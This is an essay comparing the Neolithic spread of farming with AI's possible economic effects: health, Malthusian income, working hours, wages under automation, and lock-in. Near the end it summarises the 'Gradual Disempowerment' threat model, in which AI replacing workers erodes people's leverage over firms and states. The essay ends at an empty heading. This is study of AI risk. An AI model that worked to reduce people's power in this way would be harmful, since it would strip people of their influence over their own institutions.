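A first detection gives only the latest date at which a disease could have begun to infect people. Most of the samples came from a dense bone near the ear, which preserves microbial DNA less well than teeth do. The method also misses RNA viruses, such as measles and influenza, and is unlikely to find tuberculosis. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* describes a sheep from about 8,000 years ago that carried the bacterium that causes brucellosis, so at least one livestock disease was circulating long before Sikora and colleagues could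 detect any in humans. The team argues that its timing is still about right, because the conditions that spread one animal disease also spread others. It also found more infection among steppe herders than among people farther west, which suggests that living with large herds was more dangerous than growing crops.

Foragers could suffer epidemics too. Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago*, tested 46 people from four cemeteries in Siberia and found plague in 18 of them (39 per cent). Many of the dead were children aged 8 to 11. The researchers used family relationships among the dead to show that the first outbreak killed its victims within a single generation. These communities had no domestic animals except dogs, and may have caught the disease from marmots, its main carriers in the region today.

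Plague could therefore become an epidemic without farm villages or livestock. The 39 per cent rate comes from cemeteries where plague had struck, all of them along one river, so it does not show that foragers suffered from plague as often as farmers did.

Few of these infections would be visible on a skeleton, and those that kill within days leave no time for bones or teeth to change. At Bury, a Neolithic burial site in France, *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* identified plague in four people and relapsing fever in two, although an earlier examination of the teeth and jaws buried there had found no sign of poor conditions.

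### Why healthy people can leave sick-looking skeletons

The last point is part of a wider problem that James Wood and colleagues named the osteological paradox in 1992. A lesion takes time to form, so it shows that someone lived with a disease for a while. A skeleton without lesions may belong to a person who never fell ill, or to one who died before the bone could react. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later debate about the paradox.

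A healthier village can leave behind more skeletons with signs of disease. In two hypothetical villages of 100 children each, 60 children catch the same disease. The children in the first village are badly nourished, so 50 of the 60 die within weeks, too soon for the disease to mark their bones, and the other 10 recover with lasting lesions. The children in the second village are well fed, so only 10 die and 50 recover with lesions. An archaeologist who later digs up all 100 members of each group will find lesions on 10 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second, and could wrongly conclude that the second village was less healthy.

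More lesions among early farmers could therefore mean that farming helped sick children survive. The same argument can apply to height, since adult foragers would look tall if their stunted children usually died young. Average age at death is also misleading, because a growing population has a large share of children. It buries more of them, so the average falls even if everyone's chances of survival stay the same. Farming populations often grew, so a lower average age at death among them is weak evidence of shorter lives.

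The paradox shows only that the traditional reading may be wrong. Researchers can sometimes test that reading by checking whether people with a given mark died younger than others in the same community. Among the Ancestral Puebloans of the American Southwest, people with enamel defects died younger. In medieval London, people whose bone lesions were still active at death had poorer survival, while those whose lesions had healed had better survival than their peers. Studies that count active and healed lesions together may therefore combine signs of weakness with signs of resilience.

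*Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) examines the porous skull lesions in living people, whose health could be measured. The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon live mainly by small-scale farming, fishing and hunting, and suffer many infections. The researchers compared skull scans of 375 Tsimane adults aged about 40 or over with medical records covering up to two decades. Forty-six people had lesions in the skull vault and 23 had them in the eye sockets.

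People with eye-socket lesions had about 31 per cent fewer B cells, which make antibodies, and about half as many of the T cells that respond to new infections. Vault lesions were not clearly linked to any measure of health. Neither kind of lesion was linked to ordinary respiratory infections or to anaemia in adulthood. One person whose skull had the textbook sign of severe childhood anaemia had normal blood as an adult.

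This test is useful but small, since only seven people with eye-socket lesions had the detailed immune measurements. The study included only people who had survived to middle age, and nearly a quarter of Tsimane die in childhood, so it may underestimate how dangerous the lesions' causes are. Adult blood samples also can't show whether someone was anaemic as a child. Still, the result gives archaeologists some reason to trust eye-socket lesions as a sign of lasting weakness, but no reason to treat vault lesions the same way. Older studies that used either type as proof of anaemia in adults should be re-examined.

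### Health and quality of life

Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, guesses that farming noticeably lowered the quality of life, but his reasons have little to do with health. He found that child mortality was similar before farming and in more recent societies, and stayed very high until modern times. Average male height was about 1.60 to 1.68 m before farming and 1.64 to 1.69 m in later Europe. Life expectancy among today's foragers is about 35 years, much the same as in eighteenth-century Sweden.

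These comparisons leave out the start of farming, the period that matters most. The European height data begin around the year 0, thousands of years later, so they would not show a Neolithic dip from which farmers had since recovered. Karnofsky's figures are stronger evidence that farming brought no lasting improvement in health before industrialization than that it did no harm at first.

Karnofsky's guess that life became worse rests mainly on hierarchy, slavery and violence. He thinks rates of violent death may have roughly doubled as people moved from nomadic, fairly equal bands to settled, unequal societies. But some settled foragers, such as those of North America's north-west coast, also kept slaves, so settlement may have mattered more than farming. Of the 16 aspects of life in his summary, Karnofsky marks eight as unknown, including happiness, friendship and the use of time. He might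 change his mind if he came to trust the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy, because health would then have been improving all along.

### Where the claim holds

The evidence that health declined is strongest for central and southern Europe between about 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. Farmers there were probably a few centimetres shorter than they would have been in better conditions, and evidence from growth, genes and later recovery supports a decline. Even there, farming may have worsened a decline that had already begun. By the Bronze Age, conditions for children had improved in much of the region.

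Judged by height, the claim that farming made people less healthy fails in northern Europe, where people grew taller. Early farmers in the Levant and China, who had millennia to adjust to crops that suited their surroundings, show no clear loss of height. In the Nile Valley, enamel defects suggest that early farmers went through a period of poor health that their height does not show. South Asians became shorter over a very long period, but migration and the variety of crops and climates make the cause uncertain. The claim may be right in the Americas, the source of much of the original evidence, but none of the recent studies of body size covers them.

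AI does not narrow people's diets, crowd them together with livestock or shorten the gap between births, but it could still raise output while many people's lives become worse. Farming may have done this in the central Mediterranean, where it supported a growing population while the average body shrank. Anyone who counted only harvests or people would have called it a success. The harms of early industry are a closer precedent for what AI might do. The Neolithic evidence can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because the causes of harm were different. But it does give economists a reason to measure health, working hours and satisfaction alongside output, which they can do while the change is happening.

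## Why more food did not make farmers richer

Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, but such a gain tends not to make people better off for long. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus explained that the population grows until the extra people use up the extra food.

### A model of population and income

Suppose that income per person, *y*, depends on productivity, *A*, and on the number of people, *N*, who share a fixed area of land:

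*y* = *A*/√*N*

For early farmers, income was mostly food. Diminishing returns can be represented by making total output proportional to the square root of the population. Four times as many people on the same land then produce only twice as much food, so each has half as much.

Suppose a better crop doubles *A*. At first everyone has twice as much to eat. Parents can then feed more children, so *N* grows and *y* falls. Income returns to its old level once √*N* has doubled, which means the population has quadrupled. At 0.1 per cent growth a year, that takes about 1,400 years.

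Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, use a more detailed version to show what determines the old level. In their model, parents spend a fixed share *γ* of their income on children, and each child costs *ρ* to raise. Each adult therefore has *γy*/*ρ* surviving children. The population stops growing when each adult leaves exactly one successor, which happens when

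*y* = *ρ*/*γ*

In this formula, long-run income depends only on how much a child costs and what share of their income parents spend on children, not on productivity.

In the model, income returns to its old level but does not fall below it. If farmers were less healthy than foragers, as they probably were in parts of Europe, there must have been another cause. One possible cause is that farming reduced the resources parents needed to raise a child. Wells and Stock point out that mothers could wean babies earlier on cereals, and that children could herd animals or pick up leftover grain after the harvest. If raising a child took a fifth fewer resources, after subtracting what the child produced, the population would grow until income was a fifth lower than it had been among foragers. Nobody can measure these resources for Neolithic families, so the explanation is speculative.

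Disease is another possible cause, and it could have harmed farmers without making them poorer. In this kind of model, an infection that permanently raised the death rate would even increase survivors' income, because fewer people would share the land.

### More births, then more deaths

Cemeteries provide evidence that births increased when farming began. Archaeologists count the skeletons of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 and divide by the number who died at 5 or older. They leave out younger children because cemeteries often contain too few of their remains. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* explains that this ratio is higher in a growing population, which has relatively more children.

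Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel applied this method to about 200 cemeteries. In *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions*, he reports an abrupt rise in fertility and attributes it to a change in mothers' energy supply when they gave up mobile foraging. Wells and Stock cite his estimate that the average number of births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10.

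Ten is an extremely high average, and the method does not measure births directly. The ratio also rises if more older children and teenagers die, and new infections could have caused such deaths. But it is plausible that fertility rose. Among the Agta of the Philippines, *Demography of grandmothering* reports a fertility rate of 7.7 births for settled mothers, who farm more, and 6.6 for mobile mothers, who forage more.

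*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reanalyses 101 European cemeteries. The median share of young skeletons was 16 per cent before farming arrived and 27 per cent afterwards. Population growth seems to have lasted about 720 years. The paper also estimates population size from 8,023 radiocarbon dates across 24 regions. These estimates show a boom followed within centuries by a general collapse, while the cemeteries show only a later dip, which could be due to chance.

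According to Bocquet-Appel's theory, which *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarises, the population grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year until deaths, especially among infants, caught up with births. At that growth rate, a population quadruples in 70 to 140 years instead of 1,400, so only three to six generations would have enjoyed the extra food. The theory fits the Malthusian model well, but neither explains a collapse. In the simple model, a population approaches its limit and stays there. Populations may have collapsed because farmers exhausted their soil, fought one another or suffered epidemics.

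The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that population growth came first, and that growing populations ran short of food and had to produce it more intensively. Downey and colleagues found no sign in the cemeteries of population growth before farming, though their radiocarbon dates suggest that forager numbers were rising slowly.

Even clear evidence of crowding would not prove that population pressure drove innovation. Lemmen (2011), in *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture*, simulated a society in which population and technology affect each other. Innovation was fastest when population pressure was high, as Boserup would expect, but a closer look showed that technology was driving the change. Whether population pressure or technology came first, Malthus's argument still applies to what happened once farmers could produce more.

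### Denser but not richer

If Malthus was right, places that had farmed longer should have had more people but not higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested this by estimating when most people in the territory of each modern country began to farm. They compared these dates with population density and income per person in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, allowing for differences in land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. The table gives the percentage change in population density and income associated with a 1 per cent longer history of farming.

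| Year | Population density | Income per person | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.01 | +0.11 | 29 |
| 1000 | +0.83 | +0.07 | 26 |
| 1500 | +1.34 | +0.16 | 31 |

All three effects on density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. Based on the figures for 1500, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another would have been about 2.5 times as densely populated but only 12 per cent richer. The margin of error for income runs from about 7 per cent poorer to 34 per cent richer, so a modest gain is possible, but even a 34 per cent gain would be far smaller than the effect on population.

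The regions that farmed early might have become crowded for some other reason. To check, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory. These species affected when farming began, but probably had little other influence on population thousands of years later. With this method, the estimated effect on density in 1500 rose to 2.08 per cent across 96 countries. Too few countries have income estimates to run the same check on income.

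The quality of the data is a more serious problem. The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, with its admitted guesswork, and the income figures come from Angus Maddison. The result would be circular if Maddison had assumed that people before industry always lived near subsistence, but he said he had not. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, the effects on income stayed small, although the effect for the year 1000 became marginally significant. These findings reasonably support Malthus's theory for established farming societies, but they do not test whether the first farmers were poorer than foragers, because by the year 1 most of these countries had been farming for millennia.

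### How long foragers and farmers worked

Income per person does not account for hours worked. Farmers who ate as well as foragers but worked twice as long would have been worse off. In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers the "original affluent society" and argued that they needed to work only two to four hours a day. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, note that he had little data and that critics soon questioned how he separated work from leisure. Many foraged foods also take a long time to prepare at camp.

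Comparing distant peoples makes it hard to separate the effects of farming from those of climate and custom. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, avoided much of this problem by comparing ten camps of the Agta. Four times a day, they recorded what everyone was doing. Farming and other non-foraging jobs made up between 0 and 80 per cent of work outside camp. Leisure took up about a third of daylight time on average across all camps, and it fell by about 15 percentage points from the lowest share of non-foraging work to the highest. The fall was largest among women, and the fall among men could be due to chance. The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) puts the extra work at around ten hours a week.

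Ten camps is a small sample, and the Agta differ from the first farmers in ways that matter here. Few of them own rice fields, so most of their farm work is on other people's land. Agta foragers trade about half of their meat and fish, mostly for rice and other farm products. The rice they get has about 2.5 times as many calories as the meat they trade for it, and 3.5 times as many as the fish. Before there were farmers, foragers couldn't make this trade and would have needed to work longer for the same food. So although the study is good evidence about the Agta, it is weak evidence that taking up farming in the Neolithic meant longer hours.

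Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, found no general difference between the hours foragers and farmers work. They compared 14 foraging societies with 22 that grow crops on a small scale, counting tool-making, food preparation and fetching water and firewood as work. The farmers averaged 4.1 hours a day getting food and the foragers 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The farmers produced 2,162 calories an hour and the foragers 729. That gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two groups overlap widely, with foraging in some places producing as many calories an hour as farming or more.

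Modern farmers have fully domesticated crops and often metal tools, which the first farmers lacked. *Spread of the cycles* reports that early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging. It also notes that returns from foraging fall as more people compete for the same wild food, while farmers with plenty of spare land can keep clearing new fields at about the same return. Farmers might therefore have been better off than foragers while land was plentiful, and lost that advantage as it filled up. The farmers in Kraft and colleagues' data produced about 7,500 calories per worker per day, far more than an adult eats. This surplus can support a large family, and in Malthus's account population growth would eventually consume it.

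Working hours may depend more on whether people work for the market or for their own household than on whether they farm. Bhui and colleagues studied 863 adults in eight small-scale societies and counted housework and childcare as work. Men who produced only for their own households worked about 45 hours a week, while men who worked only for the market worked about 55. Women worked about 53 hours in either case. In the Agta study, by contrast, women's hours changed most. Farming may have lengthened the working day in some places, but present evidence does not show that it generally did.

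### Workers that can be copied

Richer people no longer have more children. Income per person has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, while birth rates have fallen in most countries. If AI makes people richer, they are unlikely to lose the gain by having larger families.

However, AI may lead to a similar result in a different way, because firms can copy artificial workers. Hanson has long argued that such copying could drive down wages. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a related conclusion in a model that *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises. In this model, AI can do any human task with enough computing power. Firms automate all the work that growth depends on, and wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace each worker. Labour's share of national income approaches zero.

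Suppose a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for $4. No employer has a reason to pay a person more than $4 for the same work. If someone invents a cheaper chip and the cost drops to $2, the bookkeeper's pay must drop too. The cost of adding another machine sets the wage, much as income in the Malthusian model returns to a level set by the cost of raising another person.

This second mechanism could be much faster, because companies can add computing power much faster than farming families could raise another worker. It could also be harsher. Farmers' income could not stay below *ρ*/*γ*, because the population would then shrink and leave more land for each survivor, but nothing similar keeps the cost of a machine above what a person needs to live on.

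A falling share of income need not mean lower pay, though. If labour's share falls from 60 to 6 per cent while the economy grows tenfold, workers earn the same total as before. So Restrepo's result does not by itself imply that workers will be poorer than they are now.

Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo described how workers could become poorer, in a passage that David Friedman quotes in an essay on AI. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food for fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses. He gains by switching, but the fifty men lose their jobs. Unless output rises enough to employ them elsewhere, "the population would become redundant" and workers' living standards would fall. Ricardo's horses are a closer precedent for AI than anything in the Neolithic, because they compete with the workers for resources.

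Workers with only their labour to sell could not ignore the new technology and produce what they need in the old way. Friedman argues that they would need land, raw materials and tools, and would have to outbid the owners of the machines for them. People who already owned these things could go back to the old way.

### When wages would rise

Wages can rise if AI does only part of the work and people are still needed for the rest. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows this with a model of a competitive economy. In slightly simplified form, the cost of producing one unit of goods is

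1 = (1/*Θ*) × *p*ᵃ × *w*ᵇ × *v*ᶜ

Here *p* is the price of work that AI can do, *w* and *v* are the wages of two groups whose work AI cannot replace, and *Θ* is a constant. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1 and represent how much each kind of work matters. Competition keeps the cost of a unit equal to its price, which the model sets at 1, so if *p* falls, *w* or *v* must rise.

For example, let *a* be ½ and let *b* and *c* each be ¼. If AI halves the price of the work it can do, and the other two groups gain equally, their wages double. Unlike Neolithic farmers, they do not lose this gain by having more children, but they may lose some of it if displaced workers retrain and compete for their jobs. Friedman notes that the more kinds of work AI takes over, the fewer jobs remain for people to move into.

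People may keep doing physical work for longer than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* builds on the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects can require far more computing power than mathematics or logic, though people find them easier. If the economy cannot do without such tasks and they are too expensive to automate, workers keep a share of income as the economy grows. They could keep it forever only if the tasks required infinite computing power or the supply of computing power stopped growing. The first condition is implausible, since a human brain does these tasks with finite resources. Difficult robotics is therefore more likely to delay the loss of that income than to prevent it.

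Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the scarce work to be checking results. They argue that the cost of any measurable task will fall towards the cost of computing power, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. People could then earn more by checking results or taking financial responsibility for them. This fits the evidence from software, where human review limited the gain from AI-written code. But checking would stop protecting people's pay if AI took it over.

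Lower prices could also make up for lower pay. In Friedman's example, someone who moves to a job at half the salary is still better off if everything they buy costs a quarter of what it did. For most households, housing would have to become cheaper too, and AI can't make more land. Land was the fixed resource that kept farmers poor, and it could again absorb part of the gain.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

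By late 2026, AI was doing too little of the world's work to set wages across the economy. American workers used it for only a small share of their working hours, and most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment at their firms. An executive might miss a small effect, such as a vacancy left unfilled, but would probably notice if AI had replaced a large part of the staff.

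AI was also creating work, notably in the construction of data centres. The builders are among the workers whose labour AI makes more valuable, but their jobs would become scarcer if companies stopped adding data centres.

Employment figures alone cannot show whether the Malthusian comparison holds. Farmers in Malthus's account always have plenty of work, but they lose income. Ricardo likewise thought that men replaced by horses might find jobs as servants. Friedman points out that farming in the United States fell from about half of all jobs to just over 1 per cent in little more than a century, with no apparent effect on overall employment. An economy could therefore have low unemployment while AI held down pay.

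Wages in occupations that AI can take over completely would be better evidence. If Restrepo's model is right, those wages should fall with the price of computing power, even for people who keep their jobs. Programmers are not yet a clear test, because employers still need them to review the code AI writes.

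## Why farming was hard to abandon

People who ate worse or worked longer as farmers could in principle have gone back to foraging, but few societies did. Farming seems to have been a case of lock-in, a state that is hard or impossible to leave even if the people in it would have preferred the earlier one. Four mechanisms may have contributed. Populations outgrew the supply of wild food, farming groups took land from groups that did not farm, property rules developed that worked best with farming, and people lost the skills and landscapes that foraging required.

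### More people than wild food could feed

Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the twentyfold difference that LaPolice and colleagues assumed for Europe. Fifty people there take up farming, and their numbers grow by 1 per cent a year. At first they can easily go back to foraging. After 70 years there are 100 of them, and wild food would feed only half of them. After 300 years the valley is full, and a return to foraging would leave 950 people with nothing to eat.

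Couples in the valley decided only whether to have another child, not whether the valley should hold 50 people or 1,000. The first two or three generations could have returned to foraging, but they had little reason to because land was still plentiful.

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, calculate how quickly a population uses up new room. Let *z* be its size as a share of the maximum the land can support, and *r* its yearly growth rate when land is plentiful. The time it needs to grow from *z*₀ to *z* is

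*t* = (1/*r*) × [ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) − ln(*z*₀/(1 − *z*₀))]

If *r* is 1 per cent, a population takes about 920 years to grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of its maximum. If an invention then doubles the maximum, the population reaches 99 per cent of the new maximum in about 460 years. Both periods are short compared with the millennia it took to domesticate cereals.

Polynesian history offers a rare test of this mechanism. Farmers who reached the uninhabited islands of Hawaii and New Zealand lived largely by foraging for a few centuries, until their numbers had grown. They came from farming societies, and the main difference on the new islands was that fewer people shared the wild food. New Zealand is a weaker example than Hawaii because it was also too cold for some of their tropical crops.

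In many places, people may have been able to return to foraging long after they began farming. Mishra and Tol estimate that in 6000 BCE, the areas that had farming by 5000 BCE held about 0.32 people per square kilometre. Richerson and colleagues use 1 person per square kilometre as a very optimistic limit for foragers. Both numbers are rough, and an average over large areas hides crowded villages, but crowding alone probably did not prevent most early farmers from returning to foraging.

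### Neighbours who farmed

A group that wanted to keep foraging also had to keep its land. Richerson and colleagues call the pressure from farming neighbours a competitive ratchet, because it rarely reversed. As farming groups grow, some members look for new fields. They may buy land from foragers or persuade the foragers to farm. Otherwise the foragers can flee, submit, or fight a much larger group. Even peaceful farmers leave neighbouring foragers with less to eat, because they hunt the same game and gather the same plants.

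Farming could spread even if farmers were no healthier or happier than foragers, as long as they were more numerous. A band could refuse to farm, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming, and it lost the choice when they arrived in large numbers. To keep a whole region free of farming, every group in it would have had to abstain, and nobody could have arranged that. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, put the number of largely autonomous human groups at the end of the ice age in the tens of thousands.

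Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the ice age, when the climate was dry and unstable and the air held less carbon dioxide, which plants need. They think farming was compulsory "in the long run" in the warmer, steadier period that followed, but the long run could last thousands of years. People in Japan lived in settled villages by 11,000 years ago, but full-scale farming arrived only about 2,500 years ago, with rice from the mainland. Californian foragers still relied heavily on acorns when Europeans arrived. Maize had never spread to them, although farmers in the Southwest used irrigation methods that later worked in California with modest changes.

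Cases like these make the hypothesis hard to refute, because its supporters can say of any surviving foragers that the ratchet had not yet reached them. The hypothesis is convincing about the direction of change over ten thousand years, but much less useful for working out when a particular group no longer had a choice.

### Property that suited crops

Bowles and Choi set out to explain why farming was so rarely invented. In many foraging groups, anyone who brings home a large amount of food has to share it, which can discourage farming. Among the Batek of Malaysia, foragers whom an anthropologist studied about half a century ago, two men planted rice, but they gave up after the others in their group harvested it and shared it with everyone.

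Suppose someone does work worth 20 baskets of food to plant a field that yields 100. In a band of 20 people who share equally, the planter receives 5 baskets and is 15 worse off. If the others respect the planter's claim to the harvest, the planter gains 80. Foraging might bring in just as much, and Bowles and Choi doubt that the first farmers produced more per hour than foragers did. But it is easier to tell who owns a field or a goat than who owns a wild herd, so farming could still leave people better off by reducing quarrels.

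Bowles and Choi treat farming and private property as a single convention, an arrangement that nobody gains by abandoning on their own. Their model explains how people adopted this convention, but the same logic applies to giving it up. In a village where every household keeps its own harvest, a family that goes back to hunting and shares its catch gives food away and gets none in return, so it needs other families to change with it.

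A custom is much less likely to collapse by chance in a large village than in a small one. Suppose that each household has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking with custom in any year, and that the custom collapses if at least half do so in the same year. In a village of 10 households, that happens about once in 600 years. In a village of 100, it effectively never happens. Bowles and Choi see the same difficulty with the original switch to farming, and suggest that larger settlements may have switched by discussing it and acting together. Once its neighbours had private fields and stores, a single household could no longer leave farming on its own, but a whole village could still have left in the same way if its people agreed.

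Property rules probably did less than the other factors to keep people farming. People in California had private boats, fishing gear and stores without ever farming, so a community beside a rich fishery could have given up its crops and kept its property rules. At Çatalhöyük, a town in Anatolia, people 9,000 years ago kept farmed food in private storerooms but displayed their hunting successes in public spaces, and presumably shared the meat. Bowles and Choi acknowledge that such mixed systems lasted for centuries and that their model largely leaves them out.

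### Lost skills and altered land

A forager has to know which plants are edible, when they ripen and where animals move. Farmers' children who never learned this could not easily live by foraging. Once the last people with this knowledge died, farmers would have lost the option of going back unless foragers nearby could teach them the skills.

In Europe, many farmers had no foraging tradition to return to, because they descended from people who had farmed for a hundred generations. Rowley-Conwy, Gron and colleagues (2020), in *The Earliest Farming in Britain*, report that domestic cattle dominate the animal bones from the first farming sites in southern England, although the forests presumably held plenty of game. Fats in early pots from across Britain show that dairying was important too. These farmers may have lacked the skill to live by hunting, or they may have preferred beef and milk,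 and we can't tell which from the bones.

Clearing woodland for fields and pasture also changed which wild foods were available, and heavy hunting reduced the game. Land can recover, though, and the Polynesian settlers show that farmers could live largely on wild food when there was enough of it. Lost skills and altered land probably made returning to foraging slow and risky, but not impossible.

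### A simulation of farming and its reversal

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which something like farming can begin. Computer agents learn by trial and error which actions bring them food. One plant is nutritious but loses out to a weed unless the agents clear the weed, carry water and spread seed. Another grows wild at random and provides a little food without any work.

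The agents began to cultivate only if wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards. To test whether the agents would return to foraging, Hamon and colleagues gradually reduced the wild plant until the agents took up farming, then restored it to its earlier level. The agents kept farming. In a simpler mathematical version without learning, the whole population does return to foraging, but only after wild food becomes more plentiful than it was when farming began.

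Hamon and colleagues call farming "effectively irreversible" in their simulation. The number of agents was fixed, so crowding cannot explain why they kept farming. Each round of training began with a new landscape, and only the agents' learned behaviour carried over. Foragers failed to discover farming where wild food was abundant, but farming could bring in more food even there, so agents who had learned it had no reason to go back. The experiment shows that a community may need hardship to discover a better way of living that it then keeps in good times, but it is not evidence that communities get stuck in a way of life they would rather leave.

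In a result closer to the Batek's problem, farming failed in simulated groups of more than about five agents because some ate the crop without helping to grow it. Farming survived in larger groups when successful agents could reproduce and pass on their behaviour. The simulation leaves out food storage and the evolution of crops, both of which probably mattered a great deal to real farmers.

### People who did give up farming

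Richerson and colleagues describe returns from farming to foraging as rare, but they list several. Farming gave way to foraging for some 600 years in southern Sweden. It also gave way to foraging in the southern and eastern Great Basin of the western United States, after farmers had briefly expanded there about 1,000 years ago. In the Levant, the Natufians had settled down and may have begun to cultivate cereals, but became mobile foragers again when a cold period began almost 13,000 years ago. Bowles and Choi add Ohalo II, a site in the same region where people cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago and then apparently stopped. Most of these communities were small or lived where farming was marginal, so these cases do not show that a crowded farming region could return to foraging.

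Population collapses should have made a return to foraging easier, because they left more wild food for each survivor. In *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023) simulated villages across Europe to see what could have caused the booms and declines that followed the arrival of farming. Changes in climate alone produced fluctuations that were too small and brief, even when they doubled the effect of climate on harvests. Adding conflict, in which a victorious village may go on to attack others, produced fluctuations of about the right size and length.

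This evidence is contested. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links population cycles to the sun and the climate after all. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds no steep fall in central Europe or southern Scandinavia, whereas Downey and colleagues found a general collapse in their radiocarbon dates. Where populations fell, they later recovered, and the long-run trend was upwards into the Bronze Age. Farming evidently survived the declines, so something besides crowding must have kept people farming. If Kondor and colleagues are right about conflict, one possible reason is the danger of living in a small band among hostile villages.

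Britain has the best-known case of a partial retreat. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) argue that cereals arrived in about 4000 BC but that people lived mainly by herding from 3300 to 1500 BC, the period in which they built Stonehenge. The population also declined, and Stevens and Fuller suspect that the climate was responsible. If the dates are right, some 70 generations largely did without the cereal farming that their ancestors had brought to Britain.

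Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tested the argument on plant remains from Scotland and concluded that the importance of crops probably varied from place to place. Plant remains are difficult evidence because they usually survive only if they have burned. Rowley-Conwy and colleagues point out that a thousand charred seeds may come from one accident, whereas a thousand animal bones probably accumulated over a long time. Grain could therefore be scarce at a few sites because few accidents happened to char it there. Even if Stevens and Fuller are right, herders had given up only one part of farming. They still depended on domesticated animals and had not gone back to foraging.

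In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), Graeber and Wengrow use the British case to argue that people were much freer to move in and out of farming than is usually assumed. They also describe societies that farmed for only part of the year, such as the Nambikwara of Brazil, who gardened in the rainy season and foraged in small bands in the dry season. In their view, many early cultivators deliberately kept farming from taking over their lives.

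The historian Walter Scheidel argued in a 2022 critique that Graeber and Wengrow give too little weight to material conditions. Seeds and bones can show that people grew few crops, but rarely whether they did so by choice. A community that gets a tenth of its food from gardens can drop them after a bad year, while a crowded valley that lives on wheat cannot. Graeber and Wengrow are persuasive about the first few thousand years, when many groups depended little on crops. Their examples are much weaker evidence about densely settled regions later on, where farming was harder to abandon.

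### Dependence on AI

AI would be hard to abandon in the same way as farming if an economy could no longer provide for people without it. By late 2026 no country was close to that, and most firms could have stopped using AI and lost only a little time.

Software teams may be the first to find AI hard to abandon. If AI lets a team accumulate more code than its staff can read, the team will need AI to maintain it, much as the valley's farmers needed wheat to feed a population that had grown because of it. For now, managers can choose whether to become this dependent, because their staff still understand the system.

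Rules could also make people dependent on AI, as property made them dependent on farming. If courts set deadlines on the assumption that software reads the evidence, a law firm that reads everything by hand will miss them. The firm could go back to reading by hand only if everyone else did, just like a farming family that wanted to go back to hunting.

Skills may fade faster with AI than they did in the Neolithic. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The comparison is observational, and the later patients may have differed, but it suggests that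 a skill can weaken within months, while everyone who had it is still at work. Doctors can retrain if hospitals notice the loss and still have people who can teach.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a form of lock-in that requires no sudden seizure of power by an AI system. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and those that hesitate lose out to competitors. People then lose bargaining power along with their jobs.

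These losses can reinforce one another, so most people may have little leverage left by the time they object. Firms that no longer depend on workers may use their wealth to influence laws, and a state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

The competitive part of this argument closely resembles the Neolithic ratchet, since each group acts sensibly but the result may be one that nobody would have chosen. But farming made ordinary people more useful to the powerful. A ruler without farmers had no grain, which is one reason early states tried to stop farmers from leaving. Gradual disempowerment would make ordinary people less useful to the powerful. That is the most important step in the argument, and the Neolithic offers no example of it.

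Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy and on governments letting a small group collect the proceeds. While voters still have influence, they could tax those proceeds or reserve certain decisions for people. The argument is a good reason to make such rules early, but nobody has yet shown how likely the outcome it describes is.

### Why AI may be easier to stop

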